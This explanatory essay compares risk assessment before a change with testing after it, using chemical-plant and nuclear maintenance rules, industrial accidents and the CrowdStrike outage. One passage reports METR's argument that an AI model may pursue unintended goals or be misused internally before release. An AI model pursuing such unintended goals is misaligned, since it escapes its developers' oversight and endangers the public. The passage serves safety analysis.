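# Assessing Risk Before a Change or Testing After It: Modifications to Safety-Relevant Systems

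## What each method examines, and when

A safety-relevant system is one that can cause serious harm if it fails or doesn't act when needed. Examples include a reactor's cooling pump, the relief valve on a chemical tank, the software in an infusion pump and railway signalling. Owners constantly repair parts, switch suppliers, add pipework and install new software. AI companies retrain models that other people then rely on. Any such change can make the system more dangerous, and there are two broad ways to find out whether it does.

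In a pre-change risk assessment, assessors use drawings, calculations and experience to judge beforehand what harm a change, or the work of making it, could cause. In a post-change test, testers check how the changed system actually behaves, before or during its return to use. Regulators of hazardous plants generally want some of each. US chemical plants must follow a review procedure known as management of change, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in *Modifications to Nuclear Power Plants* (2022), gives operators recommendations on assessing, controlling and testing modifications, including temporary ones. The dispute is over how much the assessment adds to the test, and whether every change should have an assessment.

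### One valve, from request to routine use

For example, a maintenance team at a chemical plant might propose replacing a leaking relief valve on top of a pressure vessel. A spring holds this valve shut until the pressure exceeds a set value, when the valve opens by itself and vents the contents before the vessel can burst. A hand-operated isolation valve beneath it lets a fitter remove the relief valve without emptying the vessel.

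Before the change, the team knows why it wants the change and which part it plans to alter. It also has the plant's records, though these may be wrong. *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a 1992 rule from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), requires the employer to keep many records on file, including the design of the relief system and the basis for that design.

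Screening is a short first step that decides whether a proposed change needs a full assessment or outside approval. OSHA exempts any "replacement in kind" from the management-of-change procedure, defining it as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. A new valve with the same set pressure, capacity and materials qualifies. If the old model is out of production and the nearest equivalent has a narrower outlet than the specification calls for, the change needs a review. Screening is quick because it only involves comparing a data sheet with a specification, so it covers only the part, not the work of installing it. Fitting even an identical valve requires shutting the isolation valve, and OSHA covers that work elsewhere in the rule, under safe practices for locking out and opening equipment.

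For the valve with the narrower outlet, the employer must address five matters before the change: its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any alterations to operating procedures, the time it needs, and who has to authorise it. The depth of the analysis is a matter of judgement. In *Plant modification / Change procedures*, the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) wants a competent person to decide whether the change calls for a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in which a team works through the plant drawing and asks what would happen if the flow, pressure or temperature at each point went wrong. The person who decides may not also chair the study. HSE also warns that a change can affect parts of the plant far from it, so the team has to consider all of those parts.

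The main worry with the narrower valve is whether it can pass enough gas in the worst plausible fire or runaway reaction, which an engineer can calculate on paper. At that stage, nobody knows whether the delivered valve will match its data sheet or whether the fitter will install it properly. HSE notes that a conventional HAZOP also does not give the likelihood of an accident; that takes separate analysis.

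Assessors also decide where the testers should look. After any software change, however small, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asks for an analysis of how far the effects might spread through the whole program (*General Principles of Software Validation*, 2002). The developer then uses that analysis to choose regression tests, which check parts of the program that nobody meant to alter. The quality of the testing can therefore depend on analysis done beforehand, even where no rule calls that analysis a risk assessment.

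Approval adds a signature and perhaps some conditions. The manager who signs learns nothing new about the valve, but can require that the job wait until the vessel is empty or that someone stand beside it throughout the job.

Then the fitter shuts the isolation valve, unbolts the old relief valve and bolts on the new one. This is the first time the plan is carried out on the actual plant, and the drawing may be out of date, a gasket may be damaged, or the job may run into the next shift. While the isolation valve is shut, the vessel has no working relief valve.

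Testing can start before installation, since a workshop can pressurise the new valve on a bench and record the pressure at which it opens. Once the valve is on the vessel, someone can leak-test the joint and confirm that the isolation valve is open again. OSHA requires employers to check the installation and to inspect and test the equipment from then on. If the modification is big enough to alter the plant's recorded safety information, the employer must also carry out a pre-startup safety review. Before hazardous chemicals go back in, the reviewers confirm that the construction matches the design, that procedures are in place and adequate, that operators are trained and that the change met the management-of-change requirements.

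Monitoring follows the return to use. HSE lists six HAZOP studies for a plant or a modification. The first three examine the process on paper, in increasing detail. The fourth checks that people have done what they agreed to do, the fifth is a check just before commissioning, and the sixth is a safety audit after a few months of operation. Those months may well reveal a leak, but they give much less information about how the plant would perform in an emergency, because a relief valve may not have to open for years.

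### Three sources of hazard

A change can have a faulty design even when everyone carries it out perfectly. IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, describes a plant where a stream ran through a series of heat exchangers into a vessel. The relief valve on the vessel also protected the last exchanger. During construction, the start-up team had an extra valve fitted because they thought it might help prevent back-flow. The design contractor told them it was unnecessary but not that it was unsafe. At start-up, with the extra valve closed, the exchangers took the full upstream pressure. The last exchanger, built for 50 pounds per square inch, burst at 400 and a major fire followed.

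IChemE's account does not suggest that the extra valve was defective, and a fitter who opened and closed it would have found no fault. An assessor had a fair chance of finding the problem, because the drawing showed that closing the valve cut the exchanger off from its relief valve. The contractor did look at the change and objected to it, but on grounds of usefulness rather than safety. Testers can also find a design fault, provided they put the system into the state in which the design fails. Here, the system entered that state during start-up, at full pressure.

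A tester can find mistakes in how the work was done more easily than an assessor can. Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea where 167 people died in July 1988. According to IChemE's *Piper Alpha incident summary*, workers had removed a standby pump's safety valve for maintenance and closed the open pipe ends with blind flanges, which are plates bolted over the opening. Gas condensate leaked from a flange when operators started the pump. Engineers Ireland's *Piper Alpha what have we learned* reports that nobody had leak-tested or pressure-tested the flange. An assessor can predict that such joints sometimes leak, and can call for a test. But whether a particular joint leaks depends on how one shift did its work, and someone has to inspect the joint or put pressure on it to find out.

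The same accident also involved the temporary state of the system during the work, when flanges were fitted as a stopgap. The night shift knew the pump was out of service but believed that maintenance had not yet begun. When the running pump failed, they started the out-of-service pump, which had no safety valve.

The accident closest to the relief-valve example happened at a Goodyear synthetic-rubber plant in Houston in 2008. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) reconstructed it in *Heat exchanger rupture and ammonia release in Houston, Texas* (2011). On 10 June, operators shut the isolation valve on an ammonia-cooled heat exchanger so that maintenance workers could replace a rupture disk, a part that bursts to release pressure, beneath the relief valve. The workers had replaced the disk by about 4.30 pm, but nobody reopened the isolation valve, and only a handwritten note recorded that it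 was still shut. Excess pressure could still escape through an automatic control valve. The next morning an operator began a separate job, steam-cleaning the process pipes, and closed that route too. The steam heated the trapped ammonia, and at about 7.30 am the exchanger burst, killing one worker and injuring six.

Engineers use the term "configuration risk" for the risk a plant faces while a particular set of its equipment is out of service. At Houston, this risk came from the combination of two jobs. An assessor who looked only at the disk replacement might well have accepted it, since the control valve was still working. The steam-cleaning, assessed alone, would have been assumed to have a working relief valve. An assessor could find the danger only by checking what else was out of service that morning.

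A check after the work would also have helped. Anyone who checked the isolation valve at the end of the job would have found it shut, some fifteen hours before the rupture. But no later check could have protected anyone while the disk was out. For such periods, the American code for pressure vessels requires that a worker able to release the pressure watch the vessel continuously if a relief device is temporarily blocked and the pressure could exceed the design limit. CSB found no such requirement in Goodyear's maintenance procedures.

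The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body, describes a starker case in *Temporary Isolation of Relief Devices*. In June 2005, a trailer of liquid nitrogen was venting overnight at a plant in Taiwan. The driver closed the valve beneath its main safety valve to stop the noise, and the tank burst the next morning. Investigators tested the safety valve and found that it worked properly. This result was correct but irrelevant to the danger, which had existed only while the valve below was shut. Requiring an assessment before modifications might not have saved the tank either, because the driver probably didn't think of closing the valve as a modification. Assessors can in principle consider temporary states, but only if someone reports them.

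### The double meaning of "pre-deployment evaluation"

In AI, "change" can refer to training a model or to releasing it. A developer makes a new model by training it, which means adjusting the many numbers, called weights, that determine its behaviour. Releasing the model to customers later changes how it is used. Between training and release, developers commonly run a pre-deployment evaluation, which tests, for example, whether the model could help someone commit cybercrime.

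Testing a model before deployment is a post-change test if the change in question is training, because evaluators measure what the trained model does. If the change is release, the same testing is part of a pre-change assessment, because the developer uses the results to judge what would happen if the public had access. Two people can therefore agree on "testing before deployment" while one thinks of it as assessment before a change and the other as testing after one. Naming the change each time helps avoid this confusion.

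In January 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that the AI industry had borrowed its approach of testing before release from consumer products. Crash-testing a car before sale makes sense because the main risk falls on the buyer. But a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves may steal the weights, employees may secretly misuse the model, or the model may pursue unintended goals, possibly even during training. An evaluation just before release comes too late to address these risks.

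This is the same temporary-state hazard, but it lasts for the weeks of training and internal use rather than the hours with the isolation valve shut. The other two sources of hazard also apply. Developers can choose the wrong things to reward in training or make errors in running it, and an evaluation of the finished model may reveal either kind of fault.

METR adds that a company can end the risk from outside users by withdrawing a model from public use, but the trained weights still exist and can be stolen. METR therefore wants developers to forecast a model's capabilities before training it and, at a minimum, to test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use. It still considers testing before release probably necessary but not sufficient. On its website, METR asks for outside evaluation of new models "before they are scaled up or deployed", two steps that can happen at quite different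 times.

### How often changes are to blame

The FDA analysed 3,140 medical-device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software failures. In 192 of those (79%), a change made after the software was first produced and distributed had introduced the defect.

HSE's figure is much lower. Its *Out of control* (2003) examined failures of control systems, the equipment that runs machinery and keeps it within safe limits. FMLink, a news site for facilities managers, reported the breakdown in *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004). Changes after commissioning were the primary cause of 20% of the 34 incidents, or about seven. Inadequate specification accounted for 44%, design and implementation 15%, operation and maintenance 15%, and installation and commissioning 6%.

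FDA's 79% and HSE's 20% contradict each other less than they appear to, because the two agencies counted different things. FDA counted only software, which manufacturers can alter cheaply and often, and sorted defects by whether they were introduced before or after first release. HSE covered all kinds of control systems and counted maintenance separately from changes, though replacing a relief valve could fall under either.

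Both figures are old. FDA's requirement to validate device software took effect in June 1997, after most of the recalls in its figure. HSE carried its analysis over unchanged from the 1995 edition, and its 34 case studies are a small sample, chosen to teach lessons. Neither figure is a failure rate, because neither body reported how many changes were made without trouble. The figures support only the claim that changes to working systems have been a substantial source of failures, and in device software the main one.

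People disagree about which method would best catch faults in a change to a safety-relevant system. Some hold that nobody should alter the system until someone has judged what harm the change, or the work of making it, could do. Others hold that people predict the effects of changes poorly, so the effort should go into testing the changed system, putting it into use gradually while watching it, and being ready to undo the change. A third group wants a quick screen that sends dangerous changes to a full assessment and lets routine ones go ahead with a test.

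## The case for assessing every change first

People who want an assessment before every change argue that some hazards do harm before anyone can run a test, and that nobody can tell which changes carry those hazards without assessing each one. They rarely object to testing afterwards as well. Two US rules come close to requiring an assessment before every change, one for maintenance at nuclear power plants and one for changes at chemical plants. The nuclear rule shows the reasoning more clearly because engineers can estimate a job's risk numerically before they start it.

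### The rule for reactor maintenance

In 1999 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors in the United States, added paragraph (a)(4) to its maintenance rule, 10 CFR 50.65. It requires operators, before doing maintenance, to "assess and manage the increase in risk" that the work may cause. The duty covers repairs, routine servicing and the tests that follow a repair, whether the reactor is running or shut down. Operators may limit the assessment to equipment that a risk-based evaluation has shown to be significant to public health and safety. NRC's *Assessing and Managing Risk Before Maintenance Activities at Nuclear Power Plants*, a guide from 2000, explains that maintenance on a running reactor makes equipment more reliable, but can unintentionally reduce safety margins if nobody considers the risk.

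The original maintenance rule of 1991 only recommended such an assessment. The commission gave its reasons for making it compulsory in NRC's *Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power* (1998). Deregulation of electricity prices was pushing owners to run their plants more efficiently, for example by doing more maintenance while the reactor was running to shorten refuelling shutdowns. After visiting plants in mid-1994, senior NRC managers were worried that operators were doing more of this work without properly evaluating its safety. They also thought that shift staff, planners and managers didn't understand which combinations of equipment would be dangerous to lose. Inspectors later found that some operators had skipped assessments, but the commission couldn't compel them to do the assessments because the 1991 rule used the word "should".

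Technical specifications already limited how long a reactor could keep running with a given piece of safety equipment out of service. If one of two emergency pumps broke, for example, the operator might have three days to repair it before having to shut down. NRC points out that these times are based on the assumption of a single random failure and a judgement about how long a repair reasonably takes. Allowing a few days makes sense under that assumption, because the second pump is still available and is unlikely to break in the same period.

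Planned maintenance doesn't fit the assumption, because the operator chooses when to take the pump out and can take out other equipment at the same time. Engineers call each parallel set of equipment that can do the same safety job a "train". Travers (1999), in *Final Revision to 10 CFR 50.65 to Require Licensees to Perform Assessments*, quotes an October 1994 letter in which the NRC's head of operations warned an industry body that working on more than one train or system at a time can put a plant into states that, "although not prohibited by technical specifications, are detrimental to plant safety". Technical specifications are the limits in the plant's licence, so an operator could obey all of them and still put the reactor in a dangerous state.

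A test after the work can't reveal the risk the plant faced during it. Suppose mechanics take an emergency cooling pump out of service for three days, and on the second day its backup is also unavailable. When they finish, they run the pump, measure the flow and record a pass. That result gives good reason to think the pump will work from now on. But neither pump was available on the second day, and the plant got through it because no accident happened. The test record would look the same if the backup had been available throughout.

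The industry objected to the first draft of the new paragraph, which told operators to use the assessment to ensure that the plant never entered "risk-significant configurations". The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, called such terms new and subjective. Travers rejected the claim that the language was new, but accepted that someone could read the draft as a ban on any such state, however small or brief the risk. The staff therefore replaced that wording with a duty to "assess and manage" risk. The final rule lets an operator accept some extra risk if the operator has assessed it beforehand and taken steps to control it.

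### The risk of three days' work

Nuclear engineers measure this risk by core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damage accidents per year. To estimate it, they build a model called a probabilistic safety assessment. The model includes the events that could start an accident, such as a loss of grid power, and the equipment that would have to fail after each event before the fuel overheated and was damaged. Engineers then combine the frequency of each event with the chances of those failures. A frequency of 2 in 100,000 a year means that one reactor, running indefinitely in the same condition, would have such an accident about once every 50,000 years.

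To assess a job, analysts run the model again on the assumption that the equipment under repair is certain to be unavailable. The frequency rises, and the rise lasts as long as the work does. Suppose the baseline is 2 in 100,000 a year, the frequency during the work is 3 in 10,000 a year, and the job takes 72 hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so the added probability of core damage is:

(0.0003 − 0.00002) × (72 ÷ 8,760) ≈ 0.0000023

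That is about 2.3 in a million, as much risk as the reactor would build up in about six weeks at the baseline frequency.

Operators can compare the result with thresholds in NUMARC 93-01, the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Industry Guideline for Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2015). In 2000, the NRC accepted an earlier version of this part of the guideline as one way to comply with the rule.

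| Added probability of core damage from one planned state of the plant | Advice to the operator |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Use normal work controls |
| 1 to 10 in a million | Consider factors that the model can't quantify, and take extra measures to manage the risk |
| Above 10 in a million | Don't normally enter this state voluntarily |

A second set of thresholds, ten times lower, applies to accidents that would release a large amount of radioactive material early on.

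At 2.3 in a million, the example falls in the middle band, so the job can go ahead with extra measures. The Nuclear Energy Institute suggests that managers brief the mechanics on the specific danger, lay out parts and tools in advance, have people practise on a mock-up, or keep the work going around the clock. They can also keep other crews away from the remaining pump and from the switchyard, where a mistake could cut off the grid supply. Some of these measures shorten the exposure, and others make an accident less likely while it lasts. In the example, finishing in 31 hours instead of 72 would reduce the added probability to 1 in a million, while overrunning to 13 days would raise it to 10 in a million.

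The guideline also limits the frequency itself, because a very dangerous state can pass the probability thresholds if it is short enough. At 1 in 1,000 a year, eight hours would add only about 0.9 in a million to the example's risk. The Nuclear Energy Institute advises operators to think carefully before voluntarily entering any state with a frequency above 1 in 1,000 a year, and to stay in it only very briefly. In its 2000 guide, the NRC neither endorsed nor rejected that figure, which it was still studying.

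Small risks also add up. Ten jobs like the one in the example would each fall well within the middle band, but together they would add 23 in a million over a year, more than the reactor's entire baseline risk of 20 in a million. The Nuclear Energy Institute advises plants that routinely cross the thresholds to look at the combined effect of past outages, which an operator could easily miss by approving each job separately.

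The accuracy of these numbers depends on the model, and nobody can confirm a probability of 2.3 in a million by watching one reactor for three days, or even thirty years. The Nuclear Energy Institute asks that the model reasonably reflect the plant as built and operated, and says that suitable thresholds differ from plant to plant. An error common to all the calculations matters less when a planner compares two schedules for the same work, which is often the comparison the planner needs, because the error may affect both similarly. The guideline calls planning and sequencing the most fundamental way to manage the risk, and the sequence is already fixed by the time of the post-change test.

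### Two safe jobs that are dangerous together

The case for assessing even routine maintenance is clearest when two jobs interact. A simplified reactor, for example, might have two emergency cooling pumps, A and B, either of which can cool the core alone. If the grid supply fails, diesel generator A powers pump A and diesel generator B powers pump B, and neither generator can power the other pump. In this example, a long grid failure happens once in 100 years on average, and each pump, together with its generator, has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed, independently of the other pair.

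Core damage normally requires a grid failure and the failure of both pairs, so the frequency is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in a million a year. With pump A out for maintenance, only pair B has to fail, and the frequency rises to 1 in 10,000 a year. Taking out generator B instead has the same effect, because pair A remains. But if pump A and generator B are both out, pump B has no power, so neither pair works and any long grid failure leads to core damage.

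| State of the plant | Frequency of core damage | Probability added in 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Everything available | 1 in a million a year | None |
| Pump A out | 1 in 10,000 a year | 0.8 in a million |
| Generator B out | 1 in 10,000 a year | 0.8 in a million |
| Pump A and generator B out | 1 in 100 a year | 82 in a million |

Under the industry's thresholds, either job alone needs only normal work controls. Doing them together raises the risk to eight times the level that operators shouldn't normally enter voluntarily. Doing them in successive weeks would add a total risk of about 1.6 in a million, so doing them in the same three days is about fifty times as dangerous. After the work, mechanics can start the generator and run the pump, and both will pass under either schedule.

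Real reactors have more backup equipment than this, and a plant's technical specifications may well forbid such an obvious pair of outages. Pairs in different systems, maintained by different departments, are harder to spot, but an assessor may not need a computer model to find them. The Nuclear Energy Institute also accepts a method without numbers, in which the assessor lists the functions that keep the reactor safe, such as removing heat from the core, and checks how many ways of performing each one remain. In the example, this check would show that a grid failure would leave no way to cool the core.

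The guideline requires less assessment for some jobs than for others. If only one item comes out of service, for no longer than planned, the technical specifications already cover most of what needs assessing, so the assessor may need to consider only unusual outside conditions, such as a coming storm or an unstable grid. If several items are out of service together, the combination needs a proper assessment.

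There is also an exception for unexpected events. If equipment breaks or the weather turns during a job, the operator should reassess the risk, but without delaying the people who are putting equipment back into service. If they restore the plant before the reassessment is done, the operator no longer needs to do it. Even this regime, then, allows a repair that reduces the danger to go ahead before the analysis.

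### Chemical plants

Chemical companies make a wider range of changes than reactor operators do, and fewer of those changes fit a ready-made model. An improvised pipe caused one of Britain's worst industrial accidents, the explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough on 1 June 1974, which killed 28 people. The plant processed hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, in a row of six chemical reactors, the vessels where the reactions take place. When one cracked, staff removed it and connected its neighbours with a temporary pipe that had flexible bellows at each end. Nobody calculated whether the pipe and bellows could withstand the forces from the pressurised liquid inside. The assembly held for about two months, then gave way and released a huge cloud of vapour, which exploded.

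An engineer could have done the calculation before anyone cut any pipe. A test at a high enough pressure might also have exposed the weakness, so Flixborough doesn't prove that only an assessment could have worked. It is evidence against relying on observation in use, though, because the plant ran with the temporary pipe for two months, and anyone judging the change by its results during that time would have called it a success.

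Two US accidents in 1998 are closer to the kind of hazard that a later test can't catch. *Management of Change*, an August 2001 bulletin from the Chemical Safety Board, describes both. In each case, people made up a procedure to get a plant out of an unusual state, and the fatal or destructive step involved no new equipment.

At the Equilon oil refinery in Anacortes, Washington, a delayed coker turned heavy, tar-like oil into lighter products, leaving a residue that set into solid coke in drums several storeys high. Operators normally cooled a full drum with steam and then water before opening it at the top and bottom. On 24 November 1998, a storm cut the refinery's electricity and steam supply when one drum was only about 7% full. When steam came back about twelve hours later, oil had begun to solidify in the pipe to the drum, and operators couldn't get steam in by the usual route.

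In a similar incident in 1996, staff cooled a partly filled drum with water, and when they opened it, water, heavy oil and coke poured out. An internal team recommended written procedures for partly filled drums, but nobody completed them. In 1998 the supervisor remembered the earlier incident, so he ordered the night shift to add no water and let the drum stand. The next morning he met the operators, without an engineer, to decide what to do.

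They had some evidence that the drum was cool. The exposed part of the bottom flange felt cool to the touch, and sensors on the outside of the drum read about 230°F, compared with 800°F for a typical full one. They decided to inject some steam and open it, with as few people present as possible. The workers who unbolted the drum wore breathing apparatus against toxic vapour. When an operator lowered the bottom cover, hot petroleum vapour came out and burst into flames. The fire killed the supervisor, an operator and four contract workers.

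Only the material next to the wall had cooled. That layer insulated the core, where heat continued to break down the oil and build up a pocket of hot, pressurised vapour. According to the CSB, a heat-transfer calculation would have shown that the contents needed weeks to cool, but the drum had stood for less than two days.

The supervisor at Equilon took the danger seriously and the group took measurements, but they misunderstood what the measurements meant. Supporters of mandatory assessment can reply that a good rule would have required an engineer to attend the meeting and someone to justify the claim that the drum was cool. The CSB thought that a team with experience of operations, safety procedures and engineering calculations could have prevented the fire. Testing after the change could not have helped, because the change was opening the drum and the six people died as they opened it.

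The other accident happened on 13 October 1998 at a CONDEA Vista plant in Baltimore that made a detergent ingredient. About three months earlier, the plant had stopped adding a catalyst, aluminium chloride, directly to a reactor and started feeding in powdered aluminium, which formed the catalyst inside. The powder was denser, and there was some early overfeeding, so the mixer could not stop aluminium from settling. It formed a sludge at the bottom and blocked the outlet.

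Staff tried and failed to clear the blockage with high-pressure nitrogen and a flow of oil. They then gave a sample of the sludge to a plant chemist, who found that fresh aluminium powder didn't react with water but that the sludge did, giving off heat and a white gas. He still judged water a suitable solvent. An engineer calculated how much energy the reaction could release, and the two recommended adding eight parts of water to one of sludge as fast as possible, so that the water would absorb the heat. After operators added the water, a sensor showed a temperature rise of only 5 to 10 degrees Celsius. The temperature seemed to stabilise, and the chemist and the engineer went home.

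The sensor was in a pipe where the liquid stood still, so it didn't measure the temperature in the reactor. That evening, two supervisors agreed by telephone to try a short burst of steam. The one-line written instruction to the night shift gave no duration for the burst. An operator began injecting steam continuously, and within minutes the reactor exploded. Four people were injured, and the damage came to an estimated $13 million.

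CONDEA Vista's staff did quite a lot of testing, but gas could escape freely from their laboratory sample, while the reactor was much more enclosed and contained far more of the reactive material. The first addition of water looked like a successful trial because the sensor was in the wrong place. The CSB thinks a hazard analysis of the procedure could have helped identify such problems, and that a technical manager might have noticed the plan's deficiencies if the company had required one to approve it. Both claims are plausible, but the CSB made them after it knew which vessel had exploded and why.

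The CSB's observation that neither case was an emergency is perhaps more persuasive. Work on the drum and the blocked reactor could have waited for further calculations. When waiting is safe, the drawback of an assessment is mostly lost time, and going ahead without one at Anacortes led to six deaths.

### What the chemical rule requires

In the United States, paragraph (l) of OSHA's 1992 standard, 29 CFR 1910.119, governs such changes. It covers changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures at plants that handle large amounts of particularly dangerous substances. Employers must put every change, except replacements in kind, through a written procedure before making it. The example of the relief valve with the narrower outlet showed the five matters they must address, and the accidents show why each is required.

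The employer must first set out the technical basis for the change. At Flixborough, that would have meant showing why a pipe with bellows could carry the load, and at Anacortes, why the whole drum could be believed to be cool. The employer must then consider the effect on safety and health, and how operating procedures need to change, which in Baltimore would have included how long to inject steam. The employer must also consider the time period for the change, because a stopgap can stay in service for months. Finally, the procedure must specify who has to authorise the change, so that two people can't approve it between themselves by telephone unless they have that authority.

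Before the altered process starts up, the employer must also inform and train everyone whose work the change affects, and update the plant's safety records and procedures where necessary. For bigger modifications, the pre-startup safety review then reveals construction mistakes while the pipes are still empty, so OSHA doesn't ask employers to rely on the paper assessment alone.

That review would have done little for Anacortes or Baltimore, where the hazardous material was already in the vessel. Safety there depended on someone recognising that an improvised way of emptying a drum was a change. OSHA's rule was six years old by then and covered changes to procedures, but companies often thought of management of change as something for new equipment and for safety devices that had been bypassed. The CSB therefore wants companies to apply it to abnormal situations too. It advises them to set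 safe limits for temperature, pressure and other process conditions, and to train workers to call for a review when the plant goes outside those limits. This gives workers a specific signal to stop, which is easier to act on than a general instruction to report changes.

### The nuclear rule in late 2026

The NRC is rewriting most of its regulations. An executive order of May 2025 required a wholesale revision, and in July 2026 the commission proposed a 553-page package for reactors. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* counts 17 measures, including one that would let operators make more low-risk plant changes without prior approval under a separate rule, 10 CFR 50.59. In the NRC's announcement (NRC, 2026), its chairman, Ho Nieh, says the package "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". The announcement doesn't mention the maintenance rule,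 but it is only a two-page summary, so the proposal may still cover it.

In September the commission proposed another broad overhaul. Hale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, reports that it would apply to existing plants as well as new applicants, and that the NRC wants to remove outdated requirements and make more use of risk analysis. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives expected dates of 26 February 2027 for the final version of the July package and 31 March 2027 for a package on licensing and "operational oversight", apparently the September one. Both were still proposals in early October 2026, so neither had changed what operators must do before maintenance.

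A general move towards risk analysis needn't weaken paragraph (a)(4), which already depends on it. Enforcement could change before the paragraph's wording does. Morgan Lewis, a law firm, reports that the NRC has approved a new inspection programme with about 38% fewer resources for safety inspections. NRC inspectors discovered the skipped assessments in the 1990s. With fewer inspections, operators could skip more assessments without anyone outside the plant noticing, even if the legal duty doesn't change.

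### Harm that a later test can't undo

The argument for assessing first is strongest where the harm is irreversible. If a new website design fails, its owner can restore the old one, so trying it out may be the easiest way to learn. But someone who opens a drum of hot oil can't undo it, and the first failed trial is an accident. People can sometimes avoid this by running a smaller trial, as the chemist in Baltimore tried to do, but then they have to judge whether the small version behaves like the full-sized one, which is itself part of an assessment.

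A later test also cannot protect anyone from a danger that exists only during the work, as at the Goodyear plant in Houston or when two reactor pumps were out of service at the same time. Monitoring the plant during the work can help, but someone has to realise beforehand that it is needed, find a person to do it and tell them what to look for.

Planners also have more choices before the job begins. They can postpone it until the backup pump is back in service, wait for a storm to pass, order the missing part or repair the plant during a shutdown instead. Once workers have taken the pump apart, the quickest way out of the dangerous state may be to finish the job, even if starting it was unwise.

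Postponing a change can also be risky. A worn pump may fail while people discuss its repair, and shutting a reactor down has its own risks. The Nuclear Energy Institute notes that some maintenance adds less risk while the reactor is running, because more backup systems are available than during a shutdown. A fair assessment therefore has to compare the change with the realistic alternatives, including making no change. An assessor who considers only the dangers of acting will tend to approve too little maintenance, which may make the plant less safe.

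Supporters want every change assessed, not only those that look irreversible or leave the plant exposed for a while, because dangerous changes often look minor. A job involving a stretch of pipe, a burst of steam or a closed valve doesn't seem to need a committee. Anyone who decides that a job is too small to assess has already judged its risk, usually alone and without writing down the reasons. Requiring a brief assessment of every job lets someone else see and question that judgement.

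An assessment can be brief if the work is simple and the risk is low. The Nuclear Energy Institute says the depth of an assessment should match the complexity of the planned work, and the CSB says it should match the risk. For a single routine outage at a reactor, the assessor mainly has to confirm that nothing else is out of service. The assessor still has to check this each time, because the answer depends on what other people are doing that week. In the example of pump A and generator B, each job alone falls below the lowest threshold. An operator who assessed only the jobs that looked dangerous would have let both go ahead on the same day.

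## The case for testing the change and watching it in use

Software developers often doubt that anyone can predict what a change will do to a complicated system, even after long study. They would rather spend the time testing the change and watching what it does. They advise making each change small, running automated tests on it, releasing it to a few users before the rest, and keeping a way to reverse it.

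Gene Kim, who worked on early surveys of how companies release software, explains where this view came from in his foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment) is the research programme that grew out of those surveys and now belongs to Google Cloud. Kim writes that in the early 2010s a release took meticulous planning, approvals and often hundreds of manual steps, and still caused so much disruption that companies dared to release software only once a year. The 2013 survey suggested that reliability required much smaller and far more frequent releases.

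Smaller releases make failures easier to trace and undo. If a system breaks after a yearly release of a thousand changes, engineers have to search all of them for the cause, and they may not be able to remove the faulty one without removing others that depend on it. With only one change in the release, they know where to look and can remove it.

### How a staged release works

In a staged release, a company first puts a change into use for a small share of users or machines, and extends it to more only if no fault appears. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes the process the security-software company adopted after a serious failure. An update that has passed its tests goes first to a small group of machines called the canary, which send back data on crashes, slow performance and false alarms. If the data look normal, engineers release the update to a larger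 group, or ring, and wait again, a pause they call bake-in time. If something looks wrong at any stage, they roll back to the previous version.

The benefit is easy to calculate. Suppose people use a service 10 million times a day, spread evenly over the 24 hours, and a change harms 1 in every 1,000 uses. The company releases it to 1% of uses, notices the fault and stops after an hour. The number of harmful uses is:

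10,000,000 × 1/100 × 1/24 × 1/1,000 ≈ 4

If the company had released the change to everyone and taken a day to stop it, the number would have been 10,000. The staged release does 2,400 times less harm because it reaches 100 times fewer people and is stopped 24 times faster.

| Share of uses that get the change | Harmful uses if stopped after an hour | Harmful uses if stopped after a day |
|---|---|---|
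| 1% | 4 | 100 |
| All | 417 | 10,000 |

The fault is just as likely under either method. Staging only limits how much harm the fault does before someone stops it, and only under certain assumptions.

One assumption is that the fault shows quickly. Four harmful uses in an hour will stand out if that kind of harm normally never happens. But if it already happens in 1 use in 200 for other reasons, engineers would expect about 21 cases in that hour, give or take four or five, and four more would look like chance. Rarer faults are even harder to detect. A fault that causes harm in 1 use in a million would probably harm nobody in the first hour, and the company would have to hold the release at 1% for about 30 days to have a 95% chance of seeing a single case. At full release, the same fault would cause harm ten times a day.

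The calculation also holds only if the harm from each use doesn't spread. A fault that corrupts a shared database, for example, can hurt people who never received the change. The first 1% must also resemble everyone else, and they may not if a company starts with its own employees and their well-maintained computers. Finally, the harm must be reversible, or at least mild enough for the company to accept a few cases.

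### An update sent to everyone at once

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor watches computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated the sensor. The company released new versions of the program first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out small files of detection rules to respond quickly to new kinds of attack, but it did not release these in stages.

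In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a new type of rule. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because every rule the developers tested with had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never looked for the missing value. The new type passed its automated tests and, in March, a stress test. CrowdStrike then released four rules of this type to customers between 5 March and 24 April without trouble.

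On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. An automated validator had passed both rules on the assumption, taken from the definition, that the program would supply 21 inputs. On customers' computers, the sensor tried to read the missing value, read memory beyond the end of the list instead, and crashed Windows. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million systems were affected.

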